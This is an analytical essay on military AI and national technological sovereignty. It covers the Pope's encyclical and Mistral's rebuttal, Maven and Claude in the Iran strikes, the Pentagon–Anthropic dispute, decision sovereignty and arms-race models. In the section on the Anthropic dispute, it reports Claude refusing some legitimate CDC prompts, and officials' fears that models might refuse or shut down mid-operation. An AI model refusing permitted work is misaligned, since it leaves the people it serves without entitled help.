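# Technological sovereignty and the military AI arms race: does it make conflict less stable?

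## The dispute over disarming AI or building it at home

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for intelligence, planning, target selection, cyber operations or guiding weapons. Many governments now want technological sovereignty over it, meaning that no other state or foreign company could stop them from obtaining, running or changing it. Their reasons include the risk that suppliers may cut them off and the fact that rivals already have such systems. Critics fear that when many states arm themselves this way, wars become more likely and harder to stop.

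On 25 May 2026 Pope Leo XIV presented his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, which discusses AI and the human person and calls on the world to "disarm" AI. Encyclicals are among the highest forms of teaching in the Catholic Church. Three days later Arthur Mensch, chief executive of Mistral AI, responded by telling reporters that Europe needs its own capabilities because its adversaries already use AI. Mistral is a Paris company that makes language models and presents itself as Europe's alternative to the American AI firms.

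### What Leo and Mensch asked for

The Holy See Press Office's *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) reports that, at the launch, Leo acknowledged that "disarm" was a strong word to use about AI and said he had chosen it deliberately to get attention. He compared disarming AI to the Church's long work for nuclear disarmament. He said that AI, like nuclear energy, should serve everyone, and that people should free it from the thinking that makes it "an instrument of domination, exclusion and death".

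Leo means more by the word than getting rid of weapons. Cusimano Love (2026), in *The Pope's Historic Encyclical*, quotes the definition he gives in paragraph 110: to disarm AI is to free it from "the mentality of 'armed' competition", which he finds in business and in intellectual life as well as in armies. A commercial race for bigger datasets and stronger algorithms falls under that description. Rejecting the technology does not, and Leo says so. (Cusimano Love, a political scientist, advises the Holy See's mission to the United Nations, so hers is a friendly reading.)

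The demands about war itself are narrower. Paragraph 200 sets three requirements for AI in military systems:

- Every decision must be traceable to people, so that nobody can shift the blame onto "the machine".
- Lethal force must stay under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control".
- States must agree on a shared international framework to curb the technological arms race, a competitive build-up in which each side arms faster than usual because of what the other does or may do.

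Pope Francis had already called for human control in 2024, when he said that no machine should ever choose to take a human life, as Human Rights Watch noted in *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026).

Leo allows a narrow exception for self-defence, which The Next Web quotes in *Mistral's Arthur Mensch directly rebuts Pope Leo on AI in warfare* (2026) as "self-defence in the strictest sense". It does not cover preventive attacks. Cusimano Love, not Leo, gives Ukraine's defence against Russia as an example of what it permits. Readers disagree about how much of the older Catholic teaching on just war survives. The Next Web reported that Leo had rejected it as outdated, while Cusimano Love thinks he is restoring an older emphasis on building peace and will probably keep the tradition in some form. It is hard to derive a procurement policy from the account given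 by Cardinal Michael Czerny, who heads the Vatican department for human development. In an interview that the National Catholic Register quoted in *Can Wars Still Be Just?*, he said that Leo upholds the right to self-defence and that it nonetheless remains "impossible to justify a war".

*Mistral CEO rejects Pope Leo's AI criticism* (RTÉ, 2026) quotes Mensch as replying that Europe's rivals and adversaries are using AI, and that "as long as we have adversaries that are threatening, and they are threatening", Europe needs "our own capabilities". His argument, as he stated it, depends on the threat continuing. He asserted that the threat exists, but named no adversary or weapon in the remarks carried by RTÉ and The Next Web. The reporters used stronger language than he did. RTÉ wrote of deterring rivals, and The Next Web wrote that Europe cannot risk "unilateral restraint".

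Mensch also has a commercial interest in military AI. In January 2026 the French government gave Mistral a framework agreement that lets the armed forces use its models, software and services, as Desmarais reports in *Europe's AI defence revolution*. Since February 2025 Mistral has worked with Helsing, a Munich defence company, on models that connect visual input to language and action. On 28 May, the day of his remarks, Airbus (2026) announced a partnership with Mistral that extends to "military aerospace applications". These interests don't make his argument wrong, but they are a reason to want evidence about the adversaries from other sources.

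The Next Web argues that the two men contradict each other less than it seems, since both accept self-defence and reject offensive use but differ over what self-defence requires in 2026. Mensch's quoted remarks do not mention offensive use, but the reading is otherwise fair. A European company could meet the demands for traceability and human control by selling a targeting system that records who approved each strike and never fires without a human order. Europe would still have its capabilities, though they might be somewhat slower than those of an adversary without such rules. Europe cannot create an international framework alone, because its rivals would also have to sign. Leo's broad definition of disarming is even harder to reconcile with the plans of Mistral, which intends to grow to 200 megawatts of computing power by the end of 2027 and a gigawatt by 2030 in order to compete.

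### What armed forces use AI for

Much military AI is used for routine tasks. Laura Bruun of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute told Desmarais that European forces have used it for about ten years in personnel work, logistics and maintenance. A simple model might choose which road a convoy should take. The dispute concerns four other uses.

**Intelligence and targeting software** gathers information from many reports and sensors, then proposes targets. The best-known example is the United States' Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 so that computers could sort through masses of video footage. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, took the lead on the project. According to GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war*, the resulting system puts battlefield data, intelligence reports and surveillance footage on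 one map and uses AI to detect targets.

American forces relied on Maven in the air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before. Senior US officials said the system identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, and the White House counted more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. In O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), former US official Steven Feldstein says that forces use such systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that the systems do not address whether more strikes bring victory. The strike counts measure pace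 and don't show how many targets were the right ones. On the first day of the war, a strike hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them students. A US investigation found the United States responsible, according to a *New York Times* report cited by the Arms Control Association.

Ukraine developed its own system, Delta, in coordination with NATO. Delta combines trackers, radars, satellite data and digital maps to show officers where friendly and enemy forces are, and AI analyses the result.

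**Language models for planning** read and write text, so staff officers can use them to summarise intelligence, compare courses of action or simulate a battle. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026), drawing on the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that US Central Command used Claude, the model of the American company Anthropic, for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios" in the Iran strikes. Claude was one component of the larger Maven system (Defense One, 2026), and those components can change. In June 2026 the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, stated under oath that Maven also used Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, according to SpaceWar's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*. The government filed his statement to help defend an xAI data centre against an environmental lawsuit, so his praise for Grok's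 efficiency should be treated with more caution than his statement that it was in use.

**Autonomous drones** use AI to steer or to recognise a target without a pilot's constant guidance. Ukraine flies loitering munitions (drones that wait in the air and then dive onto a target) that navigate and identify targets automatically. Bruun hesitates to call these autonomous weapons, because a commander still gives the order to strike. But Ukrainian forces are testing munitions that can finish an attack after the operator loses contact, and some of their commanders describe the human as a bottleneck. Germany and Ukraine have also launched a joint programme that will include about 5,000 AI-enabled strike drones.

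**Cyber tools** find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, or defend against such attacks. Armed forces disclose little about the ones they use. The clearest public example in Europe is an AI-powered cyber defence for drone swarms, which the European Commission's STRATUS project is still developing. A Ukrainian subcontractor will test it on the battlefield.

### Why most of it comes from civilian technology

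Unlike nuclear weapons, which came out of secret state programmes, most of the AI described above came from companies that also sell to civilian customers. The main reason is that the skills carry over. A model that has learned from a vast body of text to summarise a sales report can also summarise an intelligence report, and software that recognises objects in video can be used on footage of a street or an airfield. Cost is another reason. Training a leading model is very expensive, and a company can spread that cost over millions of civilian users, while a defence ministry would have to bear it alone. In practice, there is little separation between civilian and military work. The Airbus agreement, for example, covers commercial aircraft, helicopters, defence and space in one partnership.

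Adversaries have access to the same civilian products. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an adversary with links to Iran had used Claude to try to target US naval forces, as CBS News reported in *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* (2026). This gives some independent support to Mensch's premise that adversaries use AI. It also complicates the idea that a nation keeps its AI to itself, since Claude is an American model and US forces had used it against Iran that same year.

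### Deterrence and escalation

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to attack by convincing it that attacking would leave it worse off. A state can threaten to hit back so hard that the attacker would regret it (deterrence by punishment), or build defences good enough that the attack would probably fail (deterrence by denial). A fleet of drones that could stop an armoured column serves denial, while software that finds a thousand targets in a day could serve either. Both kinds of deterrence require the opponent to know about the capability and believe that the state would use it.

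Mensch's case, at least as RTÉ paraphrased it, depends on deterrence working. Leo distrusts that reasoning. In paragraph 194 of the encyclical he calls the idea that security requires nuclear deterrence an "erroneous belief", and elsewhere he criticises the realist school of international relations.

Escalation is an increase in the violence or scope of a conflict. Leaders may intend it, as when a government bombs a capital to force a surrender, or cause it by accident. If a drone loses contact with its operator, continues its attack and hits a vehicle of a state outside the war, that state may fire back because it cannot tell whether the strike was deliberate, starting a wider war that neither government chose. Conflicts also widen without any malfunction. Nearly nine months after the first American strikes, O'Connor writes, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and the few oil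 tankers that entered the Strait of Hormuz. That alone does not establish whether AI helped prolong the war, which might have gone the same way with slower targeting.

Deterrence and escalation are hard to pull apart, because a threat deters only if the opponent believes that things could get worse.

### The two claims

The first claim to test is that pursuing military AI for the sake of sovereignty makes conflict less stable, meaning that crises turn into wars more easily or wars become harder to limit and end. This could be true for three reasons, which people often confuse. The weapons themselves may be dangerous, in which case it matters little who made them, since a drone can misidentify a target whether its owner built it or imported it. The race may be dangerous, because hurried governments field systems they have not tested. The third reason, and the only one strictly about sovereignty,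 is that national control may itself be dangerous, because many governments would have separate systems that no outsider could limit or switch off.

The second claim is that military AI has spread too far for anyone to reverse, so a state must keep up with its rivals. This goes beyond what Mensch said in May, when he spoke of present threats but did not claim that the spread is permanent. Even if it is permanent, it does not automatically follow that a state must keep up. A state might accept that the technology is here for good and still invest in defences against it, or seek rules on its use, without matching each rival system.

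The claim that a state has to build military AI and the claim that building it is dangerous are independent. Suppose two rival states are each deciding whether to build some AI system, and each ranks the outcomes like this, from best to worst: only we have it, neither has it, both have it, only they have it. Each state does better to build whatever its rival does, because building avoids its worst outcome if the rival builds and secures its best if the rival holds back. So both build and end up with their third choice, although both would have preferred that neither build. Whether real governments rank the outcomes this way is an empirical question, but the example shows that neither claim refutes the other. One claim can also be false while the other is true. A government might build its own logistics model purely so that no supplier could cut it off, and its rivals might not care.

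Keeping up does not by itself require building at home, either. On 30 November 2026 Adamowski reported, in *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*, that Poland had signed a contract for the American system. The deal is worth $300 million, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch*, and it comes while other Europeans look for ways to end their dependence on American defence technology. Poland shares Mensch's worry about threatening neighbours as much as any country in Europe, yet it bought an American system. The threat supports having the capability, but the case for building it at home needs a further premise about what foreign suppliers might do or withhold. Mensch offered one in October, when he warned that Europe would be left with "leftovers" if it gave up on developing the most capable models, as Constantin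 (2026) reported in *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*.

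## What technological sovereignty means for armed forces

A state's technological sovereignty over a military system depends on what it could still do if another government or a foreign company tried to cut it off. Good relations with a supplier don't show whether a state has this sovereignty. An air force with no control over its foreign software may still use it for twenty years without trouble if nobody tries to take it away.

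Politicians use the word loosely, and it often gets mixed up with four other ideas:

- Self-sufficiency means making everything at home. Control requires less than that. A country that buys radar sets outright, with the spare parts and the manuals, controls them without having made them.
- Strategic autonomy, a phrase common in French and EU documents, means being able to decide on a military action and carry it out without an ally's help or permission. It covers troops, ammunition and transport aircraft as well as software.
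- Data residency means keeping data on servers inside the country. It settles where the machines stand, but not whose orders their operator obeys. In June 2025 a Microsoft France executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that data held in France would never reach American authorities without French consent.
- Military superiority means having better forces than a rival.

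Confusing sovereignty with superiority is a serious mistake in an argument about arms races. India can run its own model on its own servers without taking any control away from Pakistan or China, so all three can be sovereign at once, but they can't all be ahead. A government that wants only control should be indifferent when a rival gains control of its own systems, while a government that wants to lead will see this as a loss.

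In practice most governments, and the companies that lobby them, want some sovereignty and some superiority. When Mensch warned in October that Europe would be left with "leftovers", he was worried about falling behind as well as about being cut off. *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (Frazier, 2025), an essay by an American legal scholar who thinks the trend towards sovereignty feeds an arms race, also mixes the two. It counts American limits on other countries' chip purchases as a step towards American sovereignty, but those limits serve American superiority and add nothing to America's control of its own systems.

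### The AI stack and who can cut it off

An AI system depends on a series of layers, which people in the field call the AI stack. Frazier counts four: data, computing power, talent and energy. For military purposes it helps to split these further, because different outsiders control different parts and a cut-off takes effect at different speeds. For a medium-sized American ally, the position is roughly this:

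| Layer | Who could cut it off | How soon it would hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Fuel exporters, neighbours on the same grid | Days to months |
| Chips | The United States (design), Taiwan (manufacture), the Netherlands (the most advanced chip-making machines) | Slowly, since installed chips keep working for years |
| Data centres | A foreign cloud company, or the government whose law it obeys | At once, if the company runs the servers |
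| Data | Owners of foreign satellites and sensors | Within hours for live imagery |
| Models | The developer, if the model runs on the developer's servers | At once, or never if the state holds its own copy |
| Applications | The software vendor, through licences, updates and engineers | Weeks to months |
| Skilled people | Foreign employers who pay more | Years |

Frazier calls a stack built entirely from domestic sources *strong* AI sovereignty. *Weak* AI sovereignty lets trusted allies control some of the stack. Many countries had settled for the weak kind, he writes, by relying on chips from Nvidia, the American market leader, or on openly published Chinese models. Much then depends on how reliable the allies are. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three tiers for buying American chips. It gave 18 countries nearly unrestricted access,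 capped sales to most others and nearly banned sales to about 25. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, but countries in the middle tier had learned that Washington could ration their supply.

Frazier thinks the shortage of talent may be the biggest obstacle to strong sovereignty, because experts cluster in a few places and a country without them has to admit foreigners and accept whatever risk that brings. Language is another obstacle. Models trained mostly on English text work markedly worse in Arabic, Thai or Punjabi, so a country that wants a good model in its own language has to assemble the data itself or borrow from abroad in the meantime. Frazier is less convincing on energy, because he names France among the countries that lack the power for independent AI development, although it exports large amounts of nuclear electricity.

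### How allies came to fear a cut-off

Dependence of this kind had worried European officials for years, but two events in 2025 turned it into a political cause.

In February 2025, during talks over Ukraine's minerals, American negotiators raised the possibility of cutting off Ukraine's access to Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, according to people who spoke to reporters. Ukrainian units used Starlink to communicate and to fly drones. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX is, denied the report. In March he wrote that the Ukrainian front would collapse if he turned the service off, but added that he would never do so. Starlink stayed on, but in early March the US government paused intelligence sharing with Kyiv and suspended Ukraine's access to a government portal for commercial satellite images. Maxar, an American imagery company, confirmed the suspension. Washington lifted the pause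 within about a week, after Ukraine agreed to support a ceasefire proposal.

Neither service was an AI product, but software such as Ukraine's Delta depends on the images and messages it receives. A state that owned all the code would still have lost part of its view of the battlefield. The episode also showed that a cut-off of just a week can be useful in bargaining.

The other event began in February 2025, when President Trump placed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, over the court's arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. That May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft said that it had never stopped serving the court as a whole, and what happened to Khan's account remains disputed. European governments still concluded that an American company has to obey American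 sanctions law, even when its customer is an international body in the Netherlands. The court later chose to replace its Microsoft office software with a German open-source package.

Frazier raises a different worry, about who inside the US government could access shared systems. He reports that allies had begun to doubt American AI in joint defence projects after the Department of Government Efficiency, Musk's cost-cutting office, gave junior staff wide access to sensitive systems. He also reports that Canada had grown wary of buying F-35 fighters that would depend on servicing in the United States.

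### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is a problem for any definition of sovereignty that covers only foreign actors, because both parties were American.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic began. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers. Its terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on a wider military platform, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful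 uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. The judge later pointed out that the first threat implied the company was a danger and the second that it was indispensable.

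Anthropic refused. On the 27th Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company. Both allowed up to six months for the phase-out. Claude was part of Maven in the air campaign against Iran, which began the next day.

The Pentagon's main reason, as Hegseth argued, was that elected leaders and their officers should decide how the armed forces fight, not a supplier through its terms of service. In a memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael added technical fears that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour partway through an operation, or hide biases in a model the department could not inspect. Michael also said that Anthropic wanted an approval role in operations. He later traced this to a December meeting where, by his account, the company said the department would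 have to call it in real time for an exception to a red line. Anthropic's reasons were partly about reliability and partly about principle. Amodei wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI can do with data about Americans. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

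The law that Hegseth first invoked dates from 2010. Congress wrote it to keep adversaries from sabotaging military computer systems, and the Pentagon's instructions at the time referred to foreign intelligence services and terrorists. Hegseth also designated Anthropic under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act.

Removing Claude was slow. In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered commanders to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco paused the wider ban, but delayed her order for seven days so the government could appeal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026). A second Pentagon memo, dated 2 April, restarted the 180-day period,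 which moved the deadline to 29 September, and omitted the phrase about an unacceptable supply-chain risk.

The Air Force wanted to finish sooner. On 9 July its research laboratory told contractors to find every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). This was difficult because software companies build on one another's products, and a contractor may not know that a tool it bought uses Claude. ChinaTechNews.com's *US AI arms race* (2026), citing the *New York Times*, reports that the Air Force then told several of the largest contractors that they did not have to remove the products immediately, about a month after they had received a similar letter. The outcome of the lawsuits could change that again.

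The courts have split. On 27 August Lin struck down the designation under the 2010 law and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Michael replied on 3 September that the company was still a designated risk, contradicting the commerce secretary, who had just said the quarrel was over (Bloomberg, *Pentagon Says Its Anthropic Ban Is On, Despite Lutnick Remarks*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and thought it reasonable to fear that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and make operations fail (quoted in Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

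Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Seventeen former US officials of both parties backed the request in a brief warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, in DefenseScoop). The second designation stands for now. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged from three earlier cases that it would probably grant the request.

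On the evidence before Lin, Anthropic could not have switched Claude off in the middle of a war. The government did not rebut testimony that the company cannot see, alter or shut down a model once it has been delivered to military systems, and by August the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The two forbidden uses were forbidden only on paper. However, a model can also refuse a task because of its training, and that possibility fits the appeals court's worry better than a remote switch does. This had happened once, in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from a civilian agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

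An allied army using the same product would have been in a weaker position than the Pentagon. It could not have threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act or tested the company's claims in its own courts. It would also have had to worry about both the supplier and the supplier's government, and it was the government that ordered a stop in February 2026.

### Decision sovereignty

The dispute prompted a narrower definition that applies to domestic and foreign suppliers alike. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, argue that a state need not own the model so long as it controls how the model enters military decisions. They call this decision sovereignty and divide it into six kinds of control:

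- which outputs may inform which actions
- which model or reviewer handles each task
- when to upgrade a model, replace it or go back to an earlier version
- what the system refuses to do, and when it must pass a question upwards
- the logs that let investigators reconstruct what happened
- the final approval of any action, above all a lethal one

Wei and Shu's design makes the models replaceable. When an officer asks for a summary of enemy movements, for example, state-owned software labels the data by source and sends the request to one or more commercial models. The answers come back in a standard format, so no later step depends on one company's product. The state's software then applies its own rules, a person reviews the result, and only an authorised officer can turn it into an order. If a supplier withdraws, the software sends the next request to another model. They add that a human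 "in the loop" is not enough, because a supplier that decides which options the officer sees has already made part of the decision.

They describe five ways in which an ordinary supplier can gain influence over a customer without intending harm. It can build its policies into the model, change the model in an update, threaten to withdraw, keep the model's workings hidden, or supply a product that becomes so familiar that officers start to think within its limits. The Anthropic record supports some of these more than others. Updates were a small danger, because Claude Gov did not change after delivery and the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new model before use. Hidden workings were a real problem with every model the Pentagon might have bought.

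The paper makes an argument but reports no experiment. It promotes the authors' own design, the Energetic Paradigm, whose inner workings they keep secret, so nobody else can check whether it performs as they describe. The paper also has a gap at the fourth kind of control. An outer layer of software can add refusals to a model, but it can't remove the ones that training put in. For those, it can only send the question to a different model, which helps only if that model will answer and is good enough.

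Wei and Shu propose that buyers test whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew or failed certification. The Pentagon has in effect taken that test with Anthropic. By June Maven was also using Grok, and in September officials expected to have all classified work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The mission continued, but the change took about seven months, even though the Pentagon runs the best-funded armed forces in the world and had several rival American laboratories to choose from. ChinaTechNews.com reported that the National Security Agency nevertheless kept testing Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software flaws, because its officials said that protecting military systems would be much harder without it. A model is much harder to replace when it is clearly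 better than the alternatives.

### How national programmes measure up

No European state has gone further than France toward sovereignty over its military AI. Its defence ministry set up an AI agency in 2024 and has had a framework agreement with the French company Mistral since January 2026. If Mistral's models run on the ministry's own servers, no foreign government can switch them off, and France can have them changed, as long as Mistral's policy on how customers use its models allows it. The hardware depends more on American companies. Mistral announced in 2025 that it would build its computing service on 18,000 Nvidia chips, and for its classified supercomputer the ministry chose a machine from the American company HPE and the French operator Orange over a bid from France's Atos. A halt in American chip sales would leave these systems running, but it would stop Mistral's planned growth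 and, after some years, the replacement of worn-out parts.

The German company Helsing makes drones and combat software, but in 2025 the German armed forces' IT company chose Google to supply a private cloud. The servers are in German military data centres and have no connection to Google's network or the internet. Google therefore can't shut them down remotely, but the software will become outdated without Google's updates.

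Britain, by contrast, relies on an American company for some of its military AI applications. In September 2025 it announced a partnership with Palantir to develop AI for military planning and targeting, and Palantir promised to invest up to £1.5 billion in the country. British data can stay in Britain under British control, which satisfies data residency, but the software that turns those data into a picture of the battlefield belongs to Palantir. Whether Britain has decision sovereignty depends on details that aren't public, such as whether the ministry could export its data and working methods to another product in a usable form. The government also set aside up to £500 million in 2025 for a Sovereign AI Unit to support British AI companies, but that funding does not replace Palantir.

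China's AI stack is nearly complete. It has the power stations, engineers, data and strong models, and the state gives its developers direct funding and preferential access to computing, as Frazier describes. Huawei designs AI chips and China's SMIC makes them. The weak point is the most advanced chips, because China cannot buy the Dutch machines that print them. American experts put Chinese developers about six months or less behind the United States, according to ChinaTechNews.com. If that is right, a country can trail the leader in AI and still have a high degree of sovereignty, since China has far more control than Britain or Germany over the AI its forces use.

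India and Japan have mainly civilian programmes. India approved about $1.25 billion in 2024 for its IndiaAI Mission, which subsidises computing time and pays Indian companies to train models in Indian languages. This would reduce India's dependence on foreign models, though the work still runs largely on imported chips. Japan's largest commitment is to chip manufacturing. It backs Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 to make leading-edge chips in Japan from 2027. Japan would then need fewer foreign-made chips, but Rapidus relies on technology from IBM and a Dutch machine to make them.

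The hardest case is a state that downloads another country's open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and runs it on its own servers. No one else can switch it off, and the state can retrain it and decide when to change versions. This gives the state more control than renting a domestic model from a company that could withdraw it. But the state did not see the original training and can't fully inspect the result, so Michael's fear of hidden biases applies with more force to a model from a rival country than it did to Claude. Outside testing can reduce that risk but not remove it. The state also has no claim on the next version. If the foreign developer stops publishing, the state keeps control of the model it has but falls behind as others move on.

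### Whether partial control is enough

Almost no state meets Frazier's strong form of technological sovereignty. Frazier observes that countries that pursue it may still need foreigners for at least one layer, and the programmes above support this. Even the United States, which comes as close as any country, has its best chips made largely in Taiwan on Dutch machines. Duplicating every layer would be absurdly expensive for a country without a large technology industry.

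Frazier nevertheless expects dependence to fade, because governments will tolerate it less as AI grows more important to national power. The record since then is mixed. The programmes have multiplied, as he predicted, but Poland still signed for Maven in November 2026, after the threats over Ukraine, the court's email and nine months of public argument between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Because Poland borders Russia, it may reasonably prefer a system that works this year to waiting for a sovereign one.

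Wei and Shu give the usual reply, that armed forces should keep dependence from turning into a loss of command. They write that getting rid of commercial suppliers "may be unrealistic", and that allies can work together with different models if they share standards for data, logs and human approval. This is persuasive for a short crisis. A force that holds its own copies of the models, runs them on its own machines and has practised switching suppliers could keep fighting for months after a cut-off, and the Ukrainian case suggests that the first week matters a great deal. Live satellite imagery is the exception, because it goes out of date too quickly to stockpile.

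In a war lasting several years, a state with partial control of its military technology would gradually lose that control if it couldn't buy replacements for chips that fail or are destroyed and for software that opponents have adapted to. Stockpiles and suppliers in more than one country would slow the decline, as they do with ammunition. The amount of sovereignty a state needs therefore depends on how long it expects to fight without its allies. The official position of most NATO members is that they will not have to fight alone.

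## When building for independence becomes an arms race

A government that builds its own military AI to stop depending on a foreign supplier usually ends up with more military AI than it had before. Its neighbours can see the new data centre, the drone contract and the speech about sovereignty, but not the motive behind them. They may build more themselves, and the first government may then respond.

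### The security dilemma

John Herz, a German-born American political scientist, named this problem the security dilemma in 1950. He argued that because states have no government above them to protect them, each gathers power for its own safety. This makes the others feel less safe, so they prepare for the worst and gather more power too. In his account, this can happen even if no state wants war. A state may provoke its neighbours by arming, but it may be at their mercy if it doesn't.

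In 1978 another American political scientist, Robert Jervis, asked why the dilemma is severe at some times and mild at others. He thought it depended on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and whether defensive arms can be told apart from offensive ones. He suggested that attack has the advantage if a state must spend more than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. Arms are easy to tell apart when they are fixed fortress guns, which can't be used to invade, but harder when they are tanks, which can be used to hold a border or cross it.

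| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Arms look alike** | Most dangerous, because a state that wants only safety buys what an attacker would buy | The dilemma remains, but both sides can be fairly safe at once |
| **Arms look different** | States can spot an aggressor, though defending against one is expensive | Safest, because states can buy defences that threaten nobody |

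Software meets the second condition poorly. A program that finds flaws in computer networks helps both the engineer who repairs them and the intruder who breaks in. A model that recognises incoming drones over a city can be retrained on different images to recognise an enemy's radar. Switching a factory from tractors to tanks takes months and may show up in satellite images, whereas a model can be repurposed in an afternoon with nothing visible from outside.

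A state that wants to reassure its neighbours could put its AI into weapons whose hardware limits the damage they can do. A short-range interceptor with a tiny warhead can't destroy an airfield, whatever software steers it. General planning software offers no such reassurance. For example, the same version of Maven that helps an officer summarise reports also proposes targets.

Whether AI favours attack or defence probably depends on the weapon. In Ukraine, cheap drones that spot and hit almost anything that moves have made it very dangerous for either army to advance, which helps the defender on land. Longer-range drones have struck refineries and air bases far behind the front, which helps the attacker. Software that can produce a thousand targets in a day is most useful to whichever side is ready to strike first. The dilemma is therefore probably worse for some kinds of military AI than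 for others, and it looks worst for long-range strike and offensive cyber tools.

Making a rival less secure is not always a mistake, because a rival that feels less secure may be less inclined to attack. Scharre (2021) takes this point from the political scientist Charles Glaser in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*. But if the rival responds by arming itself, both states may spend heavily and end up where they started, or they may bring a new weapon into use that hurts them both. Scharre gives the example of poison gas. German interest in chemical weapons before and during the First World War grew partly from fear of French work on gas. Gas harmed soldiers on both sides and gave neither side much military advantage.

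### Richardson's model

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and Quaker who had served with an ambulance unit in the First World War, put this process into equations between the wars. Let *x* be one state's level of arms and *y* its rival's. Then

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two levels change. *k* and *l* measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's arms, while *a* and *b* measure how much the cost of its existing arms restrains it. *g* and *h* represent motives that don't depend on the rival's arms. Richardson called these grievances, but they can also include ambition and fear of a supplier. A sovereignty programme aimed at a supplier raises *g*.

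Suppose that a = b = 1, k = l = 0.5 and g = h = 1. Both right-hand sides equal zero when each state's arms level is 2, so the levels stop changing there. At that level, the rival's arms add 1 to each state's rate of change, the state's own motives add another 1, and cost subtracts 2.

Now the first state learns that its supplier might cut it off, and *g* rises to 2. It arms, the rival arms in response, and each keeps reacting to the other until the levels settle at 3.33 for the first state and 2.67 for the rival. The rival's level has risen by a third, although its own motives have not changed. If the rival had stayed at 2, the first state would have stopped at 3, so the remaining 0.33 is its response to the rival's buildup.

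The general solution is x = (bg + kh) / (ab − kl) and y = (ah + lg) / (ab − kl). As *kl* approaches *ab*, both denominators shrink, so the same programme sets off a much larger build-up. If *kl* exceeds *ab*, there is no stable level, and both states keep arming until something outside the equations stops them, such as bankruptcy, a treaty or a war.

The variations in the table show how much the outcome depends on the rival. In each row, *g* rises from 1 to 2, and the other numbers stay as in the first example unless the row lists a change.

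| Case | Levels before (x, y) | Levels after (x, y) |
|---|---|---|
| First example | 2, 2 | 3.33, 2.67 |
| Both sides react strongly (k = l = 0.9) | 10, 10 | 15.26, 14.74 |
| The rival ignores the build-up (l = 0) | 1.5, 1 | 2.5, 1 |
| Building at home also raises the burden of cost (a rises from 1 to 1.5) | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

The third row might describe a national logistics model that no neighbour finds threatening. In the last row, the extra cost of building at home exactly cancels the extra motive, so the rival has nothing to react to. Building at home often costs more than buying abroad, and a government that pays more per system may field fewer of them. The exact cancellation is a coincidence of the numbers, but the effect of cost is real, so a sovereignty programme need not add to the race.

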